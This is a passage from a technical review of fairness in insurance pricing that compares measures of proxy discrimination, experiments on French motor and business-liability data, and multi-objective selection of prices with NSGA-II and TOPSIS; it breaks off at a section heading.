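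To measure *proxy discrimination*, they first define which prices are free of it. These are the prices of the form

c + Σ_d v_d · μ(x,d)

where the constant c and the weights v_d are the same for every customer, and the weights are not negative and add up to at most one. The set includes the discrimination-free price, any flat price and any blend of the two. The measure is the squared distance to the nearest price in the set, as a share of price variance:

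PD = min E[(price − c − Σ_d v_d · μ(X,d))²] / Var(price)

An auditor can compute PD without knowing how the insurer set its prices, but needs a good estimate of the best-estimate price for each group.

In the worked portfolio, high mileage adds €130 to the unawareness price and €100 to the nearest proxy-free price. The excess is €30, so PD = (30/130)² = 0.05. The table compares this value with the PD of other prices, including the one from the proofs section that gave users of one phone network a €50 discount to equalise the groups.

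| Price | UF | PD |
|---|---|---|
| Unawareness | 0.36 | 0.05 |
| Discrimination-free | 0.36 | 0 |
| Phone-network | 0 | 0.68 |
| Discrimination-free, €25 more or less by payment method | 0.29 | 0.20 |

The phone-network price has no demographic unfairness but a lot of proxy discrimination, while the discrimination-free price has demographic unfairness but no proxy discrimination. The two measures separate the phenomena well, but both have weaknesses. UF does not reflect the size of the price gap between groups. It is 0.36 for both of the first two prices, although the gap between group averages is €78 under one and €60 under the other, and it would still be 0.36 if mileage changed the price by one cent. PD rises with any price difference that does not follow expected claims. In the last row, half the customers pay €25 less because of their payment method, which is unrelated to group, mileage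 or claims, and PD is four times that of the unawareness price. PD also depends on the scale of prices, although Lindholm and colleagues state that it does not. If the insurer doubled the discrimination-free price, high mileage would add €200, but it adds at most €100 to any price in the proxy-free set, so PD would rise from 0 to (100/200)² = 0.25.

PD can also be too low. In the earlier safety-course example, the proxy effect cancelled a real €60 discount. Everyone paid €220, so PD was zero.

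Lindholm and colleagues applied both measures to a motor portfolio with 165,511 policy-years, 41,608 claims and five ethnic groups, which they identify only by number. Group 1 made about 36 claims per 100 policy-years, and the other groups each made between 23 and 26.

| Price | UF | PD |
|---|---|---|
| Best-estimate | 0.0892 | 0.00924 |
| Unawareness | 0.0639 | 0.00277 |
| Discrimination-free | 0.0533 | 0 |

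Leaving ethnicity out of the model reduced demographic unfairness, and removing the proxy effect reduced it a little more. Lindholm and colleagues stress that the second reduction is not guaranteed in other portfolios.

A PD of 0.00277 is larger than it looks because it is a ratio of squares. Its square root is about 0.05, so the typical distance to the nearest proxy-free price is about 5% of the standard deviation of prices. Lindholm and colleagues compared the PD with the effect of deliberate distortions to the model and concluded that it was material. The PD also doesn't show how much the effect varies between customers. Lindholm and colleagues measure the effect on one person as the price minus the nearest proxy-free price. For some members of group 1, this reached 0.06 claims a year, about a quarter of the portfolio's average claim frequency. Drivers in that group aged around 20 were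 the most affected.

To find the source, they divided PD among the rating factors with Shapley values. A factor's Shapley value is its contribution averaged over every order in which the factors could enter, and the values add up to the total PD. The largest came from a factor they call covariate 17, whose real name they withhold for commercial reasons. One of its levels covers 17% of group 1 and less than 2% of every other group. Some factors had negative contributions, which means they reduced the proxy discrimination due to others. An insurer that deleted one of these because it correlates with ethnicity could increase proxy discrimination.

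### Splitting the effect of a rating factor

Tsanakas, one of the authors of that work, has since developed a way to split the effect of a single rating factor. Abootalebi, Tsanakas and Zhu (2026), in *Differential Measurement of Proxy Discrimination*, start from the formula for the unawareness price, in which the rating factors x appear twice, and give each appearance its own symbol:

ν(x, x′) = Σ_d μ(x,d) · P(d|x′)

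Changing x alters the expected claims of each group. Changing x′ alters only the guess about which group the customer belongs to. "Differential" in the title refers to derivatives: the rate at which ν changes with x is the factor's own effect, and the rate at which it changes with x′ is its proxy effect. With two groups, the proxy effect of factor i is

(∂P(b|x)/∂x_i) · [μ(x,b) − μ(x,a)]

The proxy effect is zero if the factor carries no information about the group or if the group makes no difference to claims. In the worked portfolio, the method splits the €130 charged for high mileage into an own effect of €100 and a proxy effect of €30. Unlike PD, this split works when the two effects have opposite signs, as in the safety-course example, where the own effect is −€60 and the proxy effect is +€60.

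Abootalebi and colleagues tested the method on two portfolios with sex as the protected attribute. In the first, which Boonen and colleagues also used, women's expected claims were about 33% lower than those of men with the same rating factors, but age was only weakly related to sex. In the fitted model, a policyholder ten years older is about 2.4 percentage points less likely to be a woman, so the proxy effect of that age difference is only about 1% of the price. When Abootalebi and colleagues made the link between age and sex ten times as strong in simulated data, the proxy effects also grew about tenfold, though age's own effect was still generally larger.

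The second portfolio had about 172,600 records and only categorical rating factors, for which derivatives are not defined. Abootalebi and colleagues therefore converted the categories into continuous coordinates and added up the two effects along a straight path from one customer profile to another. They did this for 1,000 policyholders, changing one category at a time. The median own effect was 9.6% of the average premium, and the median proxy effect was 0.24%. One influential category lowered expected claims but was more common among women, who claimed slightly more than comparable men. The proxy effect therefore reduced the discount that the category's own effect would justify.

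These results suggest that proxies for sex mattered little in the two portfolios, but they are much weaker evidence about proxies for race or credit score. In the second portfolio, the rating factors predicted sex correctly only 58% of the time, and motor portfolios may well contain much better predictors of where someone lives or how much money they have.

### Proxy effects in dollars

Variance shares are hard to explain to a customer or a regulator. In a toolbox that they released in October 2025, and that the Casualty Actuarial Society published in final form in March 2026, Côté and colleagues instead measure unfairness in dollars per policyholder. Their main measure, *proxy vulnerability*, is the unawareness price minus the discrimination-free price. With two groups, and weights equal to the groups' actual shares, this works out as

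proxy vulnerability = [P(b|x) − P(b)] · [μ(x,b) − μ(x,a)]

In the worked portfolio it is (0.8 − 0.5) × 50 = €15 at high mileage and −€15 at low mileage. The absolute value of the second bracket is the *risk spread*, which shows how much accuracy an insurer would gain by guessing a customer's group. The first bracket shows how far the rating factors let the insurer make that guess.

A related measure, *implied propensity*, can be applied to a price whose formula is secret. It is the probability of belonging to group b that would explain the price:

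implied propensity = [price(x) − μ(x,a)] / [μ(x,b) − μ(x,a)]

At high mileage, the unawareness price of €240 implies a propensity of 0.8, and a price of €260 would imply 1.2, which is too high to be a probability. Côté and colleagues treat values outside the range from 0 to 1 as a sign that the insurer is targeting a group. That conclusion is reliable only if the price excludes expenses and profit. A uniform charge of €25 for expenses would raise the implied propensity of the discrimination-free price from 0.5 to 1, and a larger charge would push it above 1.

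In the Québec study of low credit scores, Côté and colleagues used a decision tree to find the segments with the highest proxy vulnerability. The worst segment was drivers with less than three years' experience and no property insurance on record, who were typically overcharged by about $70. About 82% of these drivers had low credit scores, compared with 38% of the portfolio. The largest rebate in any other segment was $23.

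In the worst segment, the unawareness price averaged $536, about $70 more than the average discrimination-free price of $468. Whether that is an overcharge depends on the benchmark. The segment's actual claims were $540 a year, so by the actuarial standard the segment as a whole was priced fairly. The drivers most clearly overcharged were the 18% with good credit scores. The published averages imply expected claims of roughly $400 for them, so they would pay about $135 too much.

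The result also depends on where the best-estimate price comes from, since the other benchmarks derive from it. An insurer can use its own internal cost estimates or fit a new model to the claims. Côté and colleagues warn that if the insurer uses its internal estimates, any bias in them may go undetected.

### One insurer's portfolio and the whole market

All these scores describe the customers of one insurer. Suppose two insurers each charge a flat price, one €150 and the other €250. Both get perfect scores on every fairness measure above. But if 80% of group a and 20% of group b buy from the cheaper insurer, and the rest buy from the other, group a pays €170 on average across the market and group b pays €230.

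Fairness needs a stated reference population. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) argues this for machine learning in general, using the example of a company whose hiring is fair to the people who apply, after years of discrimination have changed who applies. Similarly, an insurer that has driven away most of group b could treat the remaining members fairly.

Selection also distorts the risk estimates that the fairness measures rely on. Suppose half of group b's high-mileage drivers are careful, with expected claims of €200, and half are careless, with expected claims of €300. The average is €250, as in the worked portfolio. If a rival attracts the careful ones until three-quarters of those who stay are careless, the average in the insurer's data will rise to €275. A discrimination-free price with equal weights then rises from €225 to €237.50 at high mileage. The insurer would find no proxy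 discrimination in its own tests, because they use the same data.

Burning Cost (2026), a blog on insurance pricing, summarises work from 2024 in which Côté and colleagues distinguish two such problems. A portfolio may contain the wrong mix of customers, and within each segment the customers who chose this insurer may differ from those who did not. Reweighting segments to match the market can correct the first problem, but it cannot correct the second if the insurer has no record of what makes its customers different. The toolbox assumes no selection bias. The same three researchers have since addressed the question directly in a July 2026 paper on recovering market-wide fair premiums, which SCOR Foundation's *Fairness of predictive models* lists among the project's publications.

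Fairness scores computed on policyholders' prices cannot detect when people are unable to afford cover, because those people have no policy. Another post on Burning Cost (2026) describes a simulated market with high-, middle- and low-income customers, in which every firm meets an individual-fairness rule but competition still leaves low-income customers without cover.

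## Experiments that compare pricing methods on real claims

Researchers can compare several pricing methods by running them on the same portfolio and scoring each method on each kind of fairness. Xin and Huang's *Antidiscrimination Insurance Pricing*, an early benchmark, used sex as the protected attribute, and later experiments have reused its data and parts of its design.

### A benchmark on French motor claims

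The benchmark used 100,000 French motor liability policies from 2009 and 2010 and modelled only claims for material damage to third parties. The rating factors were age, claims record, car group, car value, population density and an insurance score that combined car type, occupation, region and age. Each price had a GLM version and a boosted-tree version, both scaled to collect the same total.

Xin and Huang adjusted the rating factors with a *disparate impact remover*, which gives each factor the same distribution for men and women. For example, if the 30th percentile of age is 40 among men and 36 among women, the remover assigns an age of 38 to both men and women at that percentile. Residualising, by contrast, matches only the averages. The remover needs factors with a natural order, so it can't adjust occupation or postcode.

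*Anti-discrimination Insurance Pricing*, the working-paper version of Xin and Huang's study, gives the average premium for each sex. The table shows the boosted-tree averages. The GLM averages are all within €3 of them.

| Price | Men (€) | Women (€) | Women's average divided by men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-estimate | 131.06 | 94.50 | 0.72 |
| Unawareness | 114.41 | 123.39 | 1.08 |
| Discrimination-free | 114.24 | 123.68 | 1.08 |
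| Insurance score adjusted | 116.59 | 119.61 | 1.03 |
| All factors adjusted | 117.74 | 117.61 | 1.00 |

When the model included age but not sex, the gap reversed, and women's premiums were 8% higher than men's although their expected claims were 28% lower. Women cost less to insure than men of the same age, but the women in this portfolio were younger on average, and young drivers of either sex cost more.

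The discrimination-free price is almost the same as the unawareness price, because the rating factors barely predict a driver's sex. Young drivers are slightly more likely to be women, and the unawareness price gives them a small discount for this. The discrimination-free price removes that discount, which slightly disadvantages women.

To test stronger proxies, Xin and Huang invented ten traits that each carry a little information about sex (one might apply to 60% of men and 40% of women) and combined them into a single score. With equal numbers of men and women, ten such traits would identify a driver's sex about 73% of the time. Adding the score to the unawareness model raised men's average premium to €118.45 and lowered women's to €116.37. The averages moved closer together because the model inferred sex more accurately, but a regulator who checked only the group ratio would have recorded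 an improvement.

Adding the same score to the model with adjusted factors made the averages diverge, to €120.63 for men and €112.60 for women. This would happen if the score had not been adjusted, but the description of the experiment is unclear on this point.

The best-estimate price was the most accurate in every scenario, and boosted trees were more accurate than GLMs. How the other prices ranked depended on which factors Xin and Huang treated as legitimate and did not adjust. Adjusting population density made prices less accurate, but adjusting age or the insurance score made them more accurate and more equal between the sexes.

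Changing the ages could improve predictions because it let part of the effect of sex back into the price. The remover generally lowered men's ages and raised women's, so men paid more, and men cost more to insure than women of the same age. Xin and Huang question whether changing a policyholder's age is reasonable.

The averages in the table also suggest that banning the use of sex reduces accuracy more than equalising the average premiums of men and women, as in the pregnancy example of Lindholm and colleagues. The averages are consistent with each other only if about 63% of policyholders are men. If the best-estimate averages are right, the unawareness price undercharges men by about €17 on average and overcharges women by about €29, which gives an excess squared error of at least 480. An insurer that used sex could instead add €23 to each woman's best-estimate price and subtract €13 from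 each man's. Both sexes would then pay the same on average, with an excess squared error of only about 310.

### Six prices scored on four measures

Boonen and colleagues used the same French portfolio and a smaller one of 17,001 French policies from 2003 and 2004. They also scored each price on individual and counterfactual fairness. The smaller portfolio has no claim counts, so they modelled the total claim amount directly. Its rating factors include the driver's job, the age and class of the vehicle, how often the customer pays, and a risk score built from details such as fuel type, garage and region.

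They fitted six prices with GLMs and with boosted trees. These are the boosted-tree results for the larger portfolio:

| Price | RMSE (€) | Group ratio (1 is best) | Individual score (lower is better) | Counterfactual score (0 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-estimate | 459.10 | 0.7426 | 1,397.6 | −19.96 |
| Unawareness | 462.37 | 0.8915 | 1,399.9 | 1.14 |
| Residualised | 465.78 | 0.9462 | 1,391.3 | −6.17 |
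| Discrimination-free | 461.30 | 0.8847 | 1,362.8 | 1.25 |
| Barycentre | 461.32 | 0.8888 | 1,367.6 | 4.82 |
| Synthetic-control | 462.90 | 0.8857 | 1,316.1 | 0.0954 |

No price is best on every measure. The best-estimate price is the most accurate but has the worst group ratio. The residualised price has the best group ratio but the largest error. The synthetic-control price has the best individual and counterfactual scores.

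The errors differ by only 1.5% from best to worst, but most of each error is due to chance. Squaring the errors gives the residualised price a mean squared error about 6,200 higher than that of the best-estimate price. If the best-estimate price is close to expected claims, the residualised price is typically about €79 away from them, in a portfolio where the average premium is about €118. The increase in mean squared error is about 20 times the 310 that equal averages would have required, so parity can explain only a small part of it.

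### Why the scores favour different prices

Residualising improves the group ratio because it removes the difference in average rating factors between men and women. The ratio falls short of 1 with boosted trees, which can still pick up non-linear links, but comes closer with a GLM.

The same adjustment worsens the counterfactual score, as it did in the worked portfolio, because men and women with similar original factors have different residualised factors. Women in the median leaf pay €6.17 less than men in the same leaf.

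Boonen and colleagues also blame feature distortion for poor individual fairness, but the evidence from the larger portfolio is mixed. The residualised price scores worse on individual fairness than the discrimination-free, barycentre and synthetic-control prices, but slightly better than the two prices that use undistorted factors in the ordinary way.

GLMs generally did better than boosted trees on individual fairness because trees change the price in steps, while most GLMs change it more smoothly. Two drivers whose towns differ by one inhabitant per square kilometre may fall on opposite sides of a tree's split and pay noticeably different prices. Dividing that price difference by the tiny distance between the drivers' characteristics gives a very large ratio.

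Boonen and colleagues argue that leaving sex out should make the steps worse, because the trees then combine other factors to recover the missing information, and each extra split adds a step. The table gives this argument little support, since the unawareness price scores only 0.2% worse than the best-estimate price. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the extra splits, though, because a driver's nearest neighbour may be of the other sex, which worsens the best-estimate price's score for a different reason. The argument also requires rating factors that are good proxies for sex, and the benchmark on the same data showed only weak ones.

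The discrimination-free price is smoother than the unawareness price, probably because it averages two predictions, which shrinks any step that appears for only one sex. The synthetic-control price is smoother still. Half of each claim in its training data is an average over matched customers, so a single expensive accident has less influence and the trees have less noise to fit.

The barycentre price has a worse counterfactual score than the discrimination-free price because it depends on a driver's rank within their own sex. A man and a woman with identical factors can therefore pay different prices.

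The discrimination-free, unawareness and synthetic-control prices are all quoted without using sex, so sex has no direct effect on them and their scores reflect only differences in rating factors within a leaf. The synthetic-control price's score of 0.0954 is therefore not evidence that it differs less between a man and an otherwise identical woman than the unawareness price does, or that sex has a smaller total effect on it.

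### A network with two outputs

Boonen and colleagues also built a neural network aimed specifically at counterfactual fairness. Its lower layers process a driver's data, and two separate final layers then produce a real-world price and a counterfactual price. The counterfactual layer receives a version of the same driver with the sex switched, which comes from the synthetic-control method. Training minimises

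(1/n) Σ (Yᵢ − f_real(xᵢ))² + λ · (1/n) Σ (f_real(xᵢ) − f_counterfactual(x′ᵢ))²

The first sum penalises errors in predicting claims, and the second penalises any difference between the two outputs. If a driver has no claims, a real-world price of €110 and a counterfactual price of €130, the first term is 110² = 12,100 and the second is λ × 20² = 400λ. They chose λ = 5 for the larger portfolio and λ = 1 for the smaller by cross-validation, which tests each setting on data held out from training.

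The network's accuracy was between that of the GLMs and the boosted trees. Its median counterfactual score was closer to zero than that of the synthetic-control price, but the boosted-tree synthetic-control price had a narrower spread of differences across leaves. Boonen and colleagues prefer the synthetic-control price because it is also simpler and easier to explain.

The loss function has a loophole that they do not discuss. It compares only the real-world output with actual claims, and the counterfactual output has its own final layer, which could learn to undo the switch of sex. The network could then charge women €20 less than comparable men without penalty, because its two outputs would still agree for every driver. The scores near zero suggest that this did not happen, or that sex was not an input to the real-world price. Using the same final layer for both versions of the driver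 would close the loophole.

### Inconsistencies in the comparison

According to the study's text, leaving out sex moves the group ratio on the larger portfolio from below 1 to above 1 because age acts as a proxy for sex. But the ratio in the study's table is 0.8915, still below 1, and age is not among the rating factors listed for that portfolio, which are claims record, car group, population density and car value.

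The likeliest explanation is that the table gives either the ratio or its inverse, whichever is below 1. The figure of 0.8915 would then stand for a ratio of 1.12, not far from the 1.08 that Xin and Huang found with age in the model. Two other results point the same way:

- Women cost less than comparable men, so removing the proxy effect should raise women's relative price. The printed ratio instead falls, from 0.8915 for the unawareness price to 0.8847 for the discrimination-free price. Inverted, it rises from 1.12 to 1.13.
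- If women already paid less on average, residualising would have to charge them more than comparable men to close the gap. The counterfactual score shows them paying €6.17 less.

In that case, the text is right about the reversal, and age was in the model but missing from the list. The explanation of why age matters still looks wrong, because Boonen and colleagues attribute women's higher average risk to a concentration of elderly women, while Xin and Huang found that women in the same data were younger than men on average.

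The barycentre result is harder to explain. The ratio is 0.8888, but it should be 1 because the formula gives men and women the same price distribution. In the Québec data, the same kind of price brought the distance between the groups close to zero. Boonen and colleagues say the method has limited power because it leaves the model's dependence on proxies in place, but the formula equalises the distributions whatever the model depends on. They may have aligned claim frequency and claim severity separately, in which case the price distributions obtained by multiplying the two could still differ between men and women. Whatever the cause, these figures are weak evidence about how a correctly computed barycentre price would perform.

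The table also gives no margins of error, so small differences may not be meaningful. For example, the discrimination-free price's error is €1.07 lower than the unawareness price's. Both prices use only the rating factors, and no such price can be more accurate on average than a perfectly estimated unawareness price. The difference must therefore come from imperfect fitting or chance. Other differences this small, such as the €0.53 between the errors of the unawareness and synthetic-control prices, are no more reliable.

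The best-estimate, residualised and barycentre prices all require each new customer's sex, although Boonen and colleagues describe the residualised price as gender-free at deployment. An insurer that is not allowed to ask about sex can charge only the unawareness, discrimination-free and synthetic-control prices. Their group ratios all lie between 0.885 and 0.892, so the choice among them makes almost no difference to group fairness in this portfolio.

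The research index IDEAS lists the study by Boonen and colleagues only as a working paper. A journal version could resolve most of these points by correcting the variable list and reporting results over repeated splits of the data.

### Business liability and credit scores

Dong and Quan tested a different kind of model on a harder prediction problem. Their data cover 235,636 small-business liability policies, with 581 features, many of them gathered online. Only 1,870 policies had a claim, and the average claim was about $27,500. The protected attribute is the business's credit score, divided into seven categories, including one for missing scores.

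Their model is a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models. Transformers use *attention*, a table of weights that determines how much each input affects the treatment of every other input. Dong and Quan simplified the design so that information about the credit score can reach the prediction only through this table. During training, they switch each policy's credit score through all seven categories and penalise any change in the attention weights attached to it:

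loss = prediction error + λ · average squared change in those weights

They compared this design with an existing transformer for tabular data and with LightGBM, a boosted-tree model. On test data the results, in dollars, were as follows:

| Model | RMSE | Gap between credit groups | Average change when the credit score is switched |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 3,305.85 | not reported | not reported |
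| Existing transformer | 3,311.66 | 140.32 | 187.49 |
| Existing transformer with penalty | 3,311.97 | 53.03 | 55.97 |
| New transformer | 3,306.11 | 113.62 | 92.76 |
| New transformer with penalty | 3,310.45 | 59.47 | 0.00 |

The penalty raised the new transformer's error by only 0.13%, but it lowered the model's score for ranking policies by risk more noticeably, from 0.54 to 0.50. A plain neural network did worse than any model in the table, predicting about $202 for every business.

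The zero in the last column shows that credit score has no direct effect on the predictions of the new transformer with the penalty, but leaving the credit score out would also remove the direct effect. The main comparison doesn't include a model without credit score, so the results can't show whether the penalty improves on unawareness. The gap between credit groups fell by almost half to $59, which is still large compared with an average prediction of about $200.

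Dong and Quan also found that the penalty shifted the model's reliance from the insurer's own risk classes, which correlate strongly with credit score, to features gathered online, which they regard as fairer. But a risk class may separate roofers from bookkeepers, who have different liability risks, and an insurer would want to know how much of that information it had lost.

They ran the same test on bank-account fraud, using a million synthetic records modelled on real ones, with age group as the protected attribute. The penalty again eliminated the effect of switching age group, with little loss of accuracy. But the largest difference between age groups in the share flagged as fraudulent fell only from about 10 to 9 percentage points.

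### Several attributes or several criteria at once

Most of these experiments consider one protected attribute at a time, which can hide unfairness to groups defined by two attributes, such as young women. Computer scientists call this *fairness gerrymandering*. Suppose an insurer charges €300 to young men and older women, and €500 to young women and older men, with equal numbers of each. Men and women both pay €400 on average, and so do young and older drivers, but young women pay €200 more than young men.

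*Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes* (2025) addresses it with a penalty based on distance covariance, a measure of dependence that also detects non-linear relationships:

loss = prediction error + λ · dependence between the price and all protected attributes together

The penalty can handle categorical attributes and continuous ones such as age in the same model. An existing alternative, joint distance covariance, also penalises dependence among the protected attributes themselves, which no pricing rule can change. If older policyholders are more often men, for instance, that penalty can never reach zero. In a test on a large motor claims dataset, the new penalty reduced differences in predicted claim frequency between combined subgroups. The method aims only at demographic parity, so the experiment does not show whether similar individuals are treated similarly.

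*A Multi-Criteria Fair Gaussian Regressor for Insurance Premium* (Jamotton and Hainaut, 2026) combines individual and group fairness in one model of claim frequency. The model uses a Gaussian process, which predicts a customer's claims from those of similar customers. A function called the *kernel* defines how similar two customers are, so changing it is a direct way to apply a chosen similarity measure, much as Dwork and colleagues proposed. Linear constraints on the model's predictions impose demographic parity. Jamotton and Hainaut examine how these fairness requirements interact with one another and with risk-based pricing, and conclude that insurers should choose among several criteria according to context.

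*Double Fairness Policy Learning* (2026) separates the fairness of a decision from the fairness of its results. Treating men and women alike when setting premiums (action fairness) may not leave them equally well off afterwards (outcome fairness). The paper used Belgian motor liability data to test a method that aims for both, once with an equal-opportunity definition of fairness and once with a counterfactual one. Under each definition, the method achieved nearly the same value as the best unconstrained policy and was much fairer in both actions and outcomes. However, part of the unfairness was simulated, because the paper adjusted the premiums by sex and coverage plan to imitate real pricing.

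### How far the experiments agree

The clearest shared finding is that removing the direct effect of an attribute does not equalise prices between groups. The discrimination-free price left women paying 8% more than men in the French data, and the transformer with no direct effect of credit score still had a $59 gap between credit groups. In theory, this happens whenever groups differ in their rating factors, so it should hold in other portfolios too.

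The size of the accuracy loss is much less certain. Overall error rose by no more than 1.5% in the experiments on French motor and business liability claims, but that measure can change little even when individual prices change a lot. The direction of the change in accuracy can also vary. Boonen and colleagues found that adjusting all the factors gave the largest error of any price they tested, while Xin and Huang found that adjusting certain factors made prices more accurate than unawareness did.

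Studies also disagree on whether machine learning makes prices less fair. Boonen and colleagues conclude that boosted trees predict better than GLMs but increase unfairness, mainly because of the individual score. *Dual evaluation of performance and fairness from machine learning models* (Israni, Wolsztynski and colleagues, 2026) compared GLMs with other linear models and tree-based models on two open motor datasets, one covering comprehensive insurance and the other third-party liability. No single model was best, but the GLM did significantly worse than the alternatives on most measures of pricing and discrimination. A score based on price differences between similar policyholders tends to favour a GLM because its prices vary smoothly. A comparison of group averages need not favour it, since the GLM and boosted trees had nearly identical averages in the French benchmark.

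The evidence also comes from few datasets. The two most detailed comparisons of motor prices use the same 100,000 French policies, and both treat only sex as a protected attribute. The available rating factors are weak proxies for sex, so methods that correct for proxies have little to correct.

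## Searching for prices that balance several goals

None of the prices in these experiments scored best on every measure, so an insurer that cares about several kinds of fairness has to accept a compromise. A search algorithm can list good compromises, but someone still has to decide how much each goal matters.

### Dominance and the Pareto front

One price *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one. The *Pareto front* is the set of prices that no other price dominates. Take three prices from the worked portfolio, with two goals:

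| Price | Gap in group averages | Excess squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination-free | €60 | 625 |
| Residualised | €0 | 3,025 |
| Flat | €0 | 4,625 |

The flat price and the residualised price both close the gap, but the residualised price has the smaller error, so it dominates the flat price. The discrimination-free price is more accurate than the residualised price but leaves a gap, so neither dominates the other, and the two form the Pareto front.

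Which prices are on the front depends on the goals. Suppose the insurer also wants drivers with the same mileage to pay the same. The flat price meets this goal and the residualised price misses it by €60, so the flat price is now on the front. With more goals, fewer prices are dominated. On the four scores that Boonen and colleagues used for the larger French portfolio, none of their six boosted-tree prices dominates another.

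### Why gradient methods struggle

Most machine-learning models learn by gradient descent, which calculates how a tiny change in each model weight would change the error, then adjusts all the weights to reduce it. This requires a score that changes smoothly. The error and the ratio of group averages change smoothly, but the other two scores are harder to use. The individual score is a 95th percentile, so it depends on only one or two customers at a time. The counterfactual score is a median over the leaves of a causal forest, and a small change in prices can make the forest split customers differently, so the score can jump.

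Gradient methods also usually need to combine the goals into one total, and a weighted total can miss part of the front. Suppose three prices score (0, 10), (10, 0) and (6, 6) on two goals, where lower is better. None dominates another. With weight w on the first goal and 1 − w on the second, their totals are 10(1 − w), 10w and 6. One of the first two totals is always 5 or less, so no value of w selects the balanced price, (6, 6).

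### How NSGA-II works

Boonen and colleagues therefore use the Non-dominated Sorting Genetic Algorithm II (NSGA-II), which needs only the scores themselves. It imitates natural selection on a population of candidate pricing rules:

1. **Population.** The algorithm creates N candidates at random and scores each one on all four goals.
2. **Non-dominated sorting.** Candidates that no other candidate dominates form the first front. The algorithm sets them aside, finds the undominated candidates among the rest, which form the second front, and continues until it has ranked everyone.
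3. **Crowding distance.** Within each front, the algorithm measures how far apart a candidate's neighbours are on each goal and adds up the distances. If the neighbours differ by 0.3 on one rescaled goal and 0.2 on another, the crowding distance is 0.5. A large distance means that few other candidates offer a similar compromise.
4. **Selection.** The algorithm draws two candidates at random and keeps the one from the better front or, if they tie, the less crowded one. The winners become parents.
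5. **Crossover and mutation.** Crossover mixes the numbers that define two parents to make new candidates. Mutation then changes some of those numbers at random.
6. **Survival.** The algorithm pools the N parents with N offspring, sorts all of them again and keeps the best N, using crowding distance to choose among the last front that fits.

The algorithm repeats steps 3 to 6 for a fixed number of generations and returns the final first front. Parents compete with their offspring, so an undominated candidate is not lost just because its offspring are worse.

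For the larger portfolio, Boonen and colleagues used 50 candidates and 25 generations, with a crossover rate of 90% and a mutation rate of 10%. For the smaller one, they used 120 candidates, 50 generations and a mutation rate of 20%. The algorithm scored about 1,300 candidates for the larger portfolio and about 6,100 for the smaller. Even a small neural network has dozens of weights, so neither search could have come close to trying every combination, and each front contains only the best candidates that search found.

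### Combining two prices

Each candidate in this search is a small neural network that combines two existing prices into one. Boonen and colleagues chose the residualised price for its group fairness and the synthetic-control price for its individual and counterfactual fairness. NSGA-II evolves the networks' weights. Unlike a fixed average, a network can combine the two prices differently for different customers. Boonen and colleagues expect it to rely more on the synthetic-control price for unusual risks and more on the residualised price for large, homogeneous groups.

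They left out the best-estimate price because it depends on the customer's sex at the point of sale. But the residualised price also depends on it, and therefore so does the combined price. An insurer that may not ask about sex cannot quote any of these prices.

The combined price that they selected for the larger portfolio, using boosted trees, compares with the others as follows:

| Price | RMSE (€) | Group ratio | Individual score | Counterfactual score |
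|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined | 462.71 | 0.9355 | 1,272.5 | −1.035 |
| Residualised | 465.78 | 0.9462 | 1,391.3 | −6.17 |
| Synthetic-control | 462.90 | 0.8857 | 1,316.1 | 0.0954 |
| Discrimination-free | 461.30 | 0.8847 | 1,362.8 | 1.253 |

The combined price has the best individual score of the seven prices. It is more accurate than both of its base prices, though it beats the synthetic-control price by only €0.19. The residualised price still has the best group ratio, and the synthetic-control price the best counterfactual score. Four prices are more accurate than the combined price, including the discrimination-free price, which an insurer can also quote without knowing anyone's sex.

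This is a reasonable compromise, but the comparison doesn't include a fixed average of the two base prices, so it is hard to tell how much the network and the genetic search add. The better individual score may also come from prices that simply vary less, since that score rewards any flattening. (The scores come from the working paper of January 2026. The study has since appeared online in the *Journal of Risk and Insurance*.)

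### Choosing one price with TOPSIS

The search returns a whole front, and Boonen and colleagues choose from it with a rule called TOPSIS, short for Technique for Order of Preference by Similarity to Ideal Solution. The rule favours the option that is close to an imaginary ideal with the best value on every goal and far from an imaginary worst case. If s_ij is the score of option i on goal j and w_j is the weight of that goal, the steps are

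rescaled score: v_ij = w_j · s_ij / √(Σ_k s_kj²)

closeness = D⁻ / (D⁺ + D⁻)

D⁺ is the straight-line distance from an option's rescaled scores to the ideal, and D⁻ is the distance to the worst case. The option with the highest closeness wins. Boonen and colleagues set the weights at 0.3 each for accuracy, group fairness and individual fairness, and 0.1 for counterfactual fairness, but give no reason.

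The seven published prices can stand in for the candidates on the front. To make lower values better throughout, take the group score as the distance of the ratio from 1 and ignore the sign of the counterfactual score. For the combined price, the group score is 1 − 0.9355 = 0.0645. The root of the sum of squares over all seven prices is 0.3519, so the rescaled score is 0.3 × 0.0645 / 0.3519 = 0.0550. The other columns work the same way:

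| | Accuracy | Group | Individual | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined price | 0.1135 | 0.0550 | 0.1062 | 0.0048 |
| Ideal | 0.1126 | 0.0459 | 0.1062 | 0.0004 |
| Worst case | 0.1143 | 0.2195 | 0.1168 | 0.0927 |

The combined price is 0.010 from the ideal and 0.187 from the worst case, so its closeness is 0.187/0.197 = 0.95. The next table repeats the calculation for every price and for three other sets of weights. In each of these three sets, one goal gets most of the weight and the other three share the rest equally.

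| Price | Published weights | 95% accuracy | 85% group | 70% counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined | **0.95** | **0.86** | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Residualised | 0.86 | 0.67 | **0.97** | 0.70 |
| Unawareness | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.94 |
| Synthetic-control | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.70 | **0.97** |
| Discrimination-free | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.94 |
| Barycentre | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Best-estimate | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

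The residualised price ranks first when group fairness gets most of the weight, and the synthetic-control price ranks first when counterfactual fairness does. Even with 95% of the weight on accuracy, the fifth most accurate price ranks first and the most accurate ranks last.

This happens because the errors differ by at most 1.5%. After rescaling, the range from the most to the least accurate price is therefore only 0.0016 under the published weights. The range for group fairness is 0.174, about 100 times as large. Accuracy has almost no effect on the result, even though the two goals have the same official weight.

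Rescaling the scores differently changes this. Suppose each score runs from 0 for the best of the seven prices to 1 for the worst. The combined price still ranks first with the published weights, but the discrimination-free price ranks first if accuracy gets half the weight and the other goals get a sixth each. A weight therefore has no meaning without a specified scale. If a regulator asked for "30% on accuracy", two insurers could both comply and still set very different prices.

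### The collapse to a flat price

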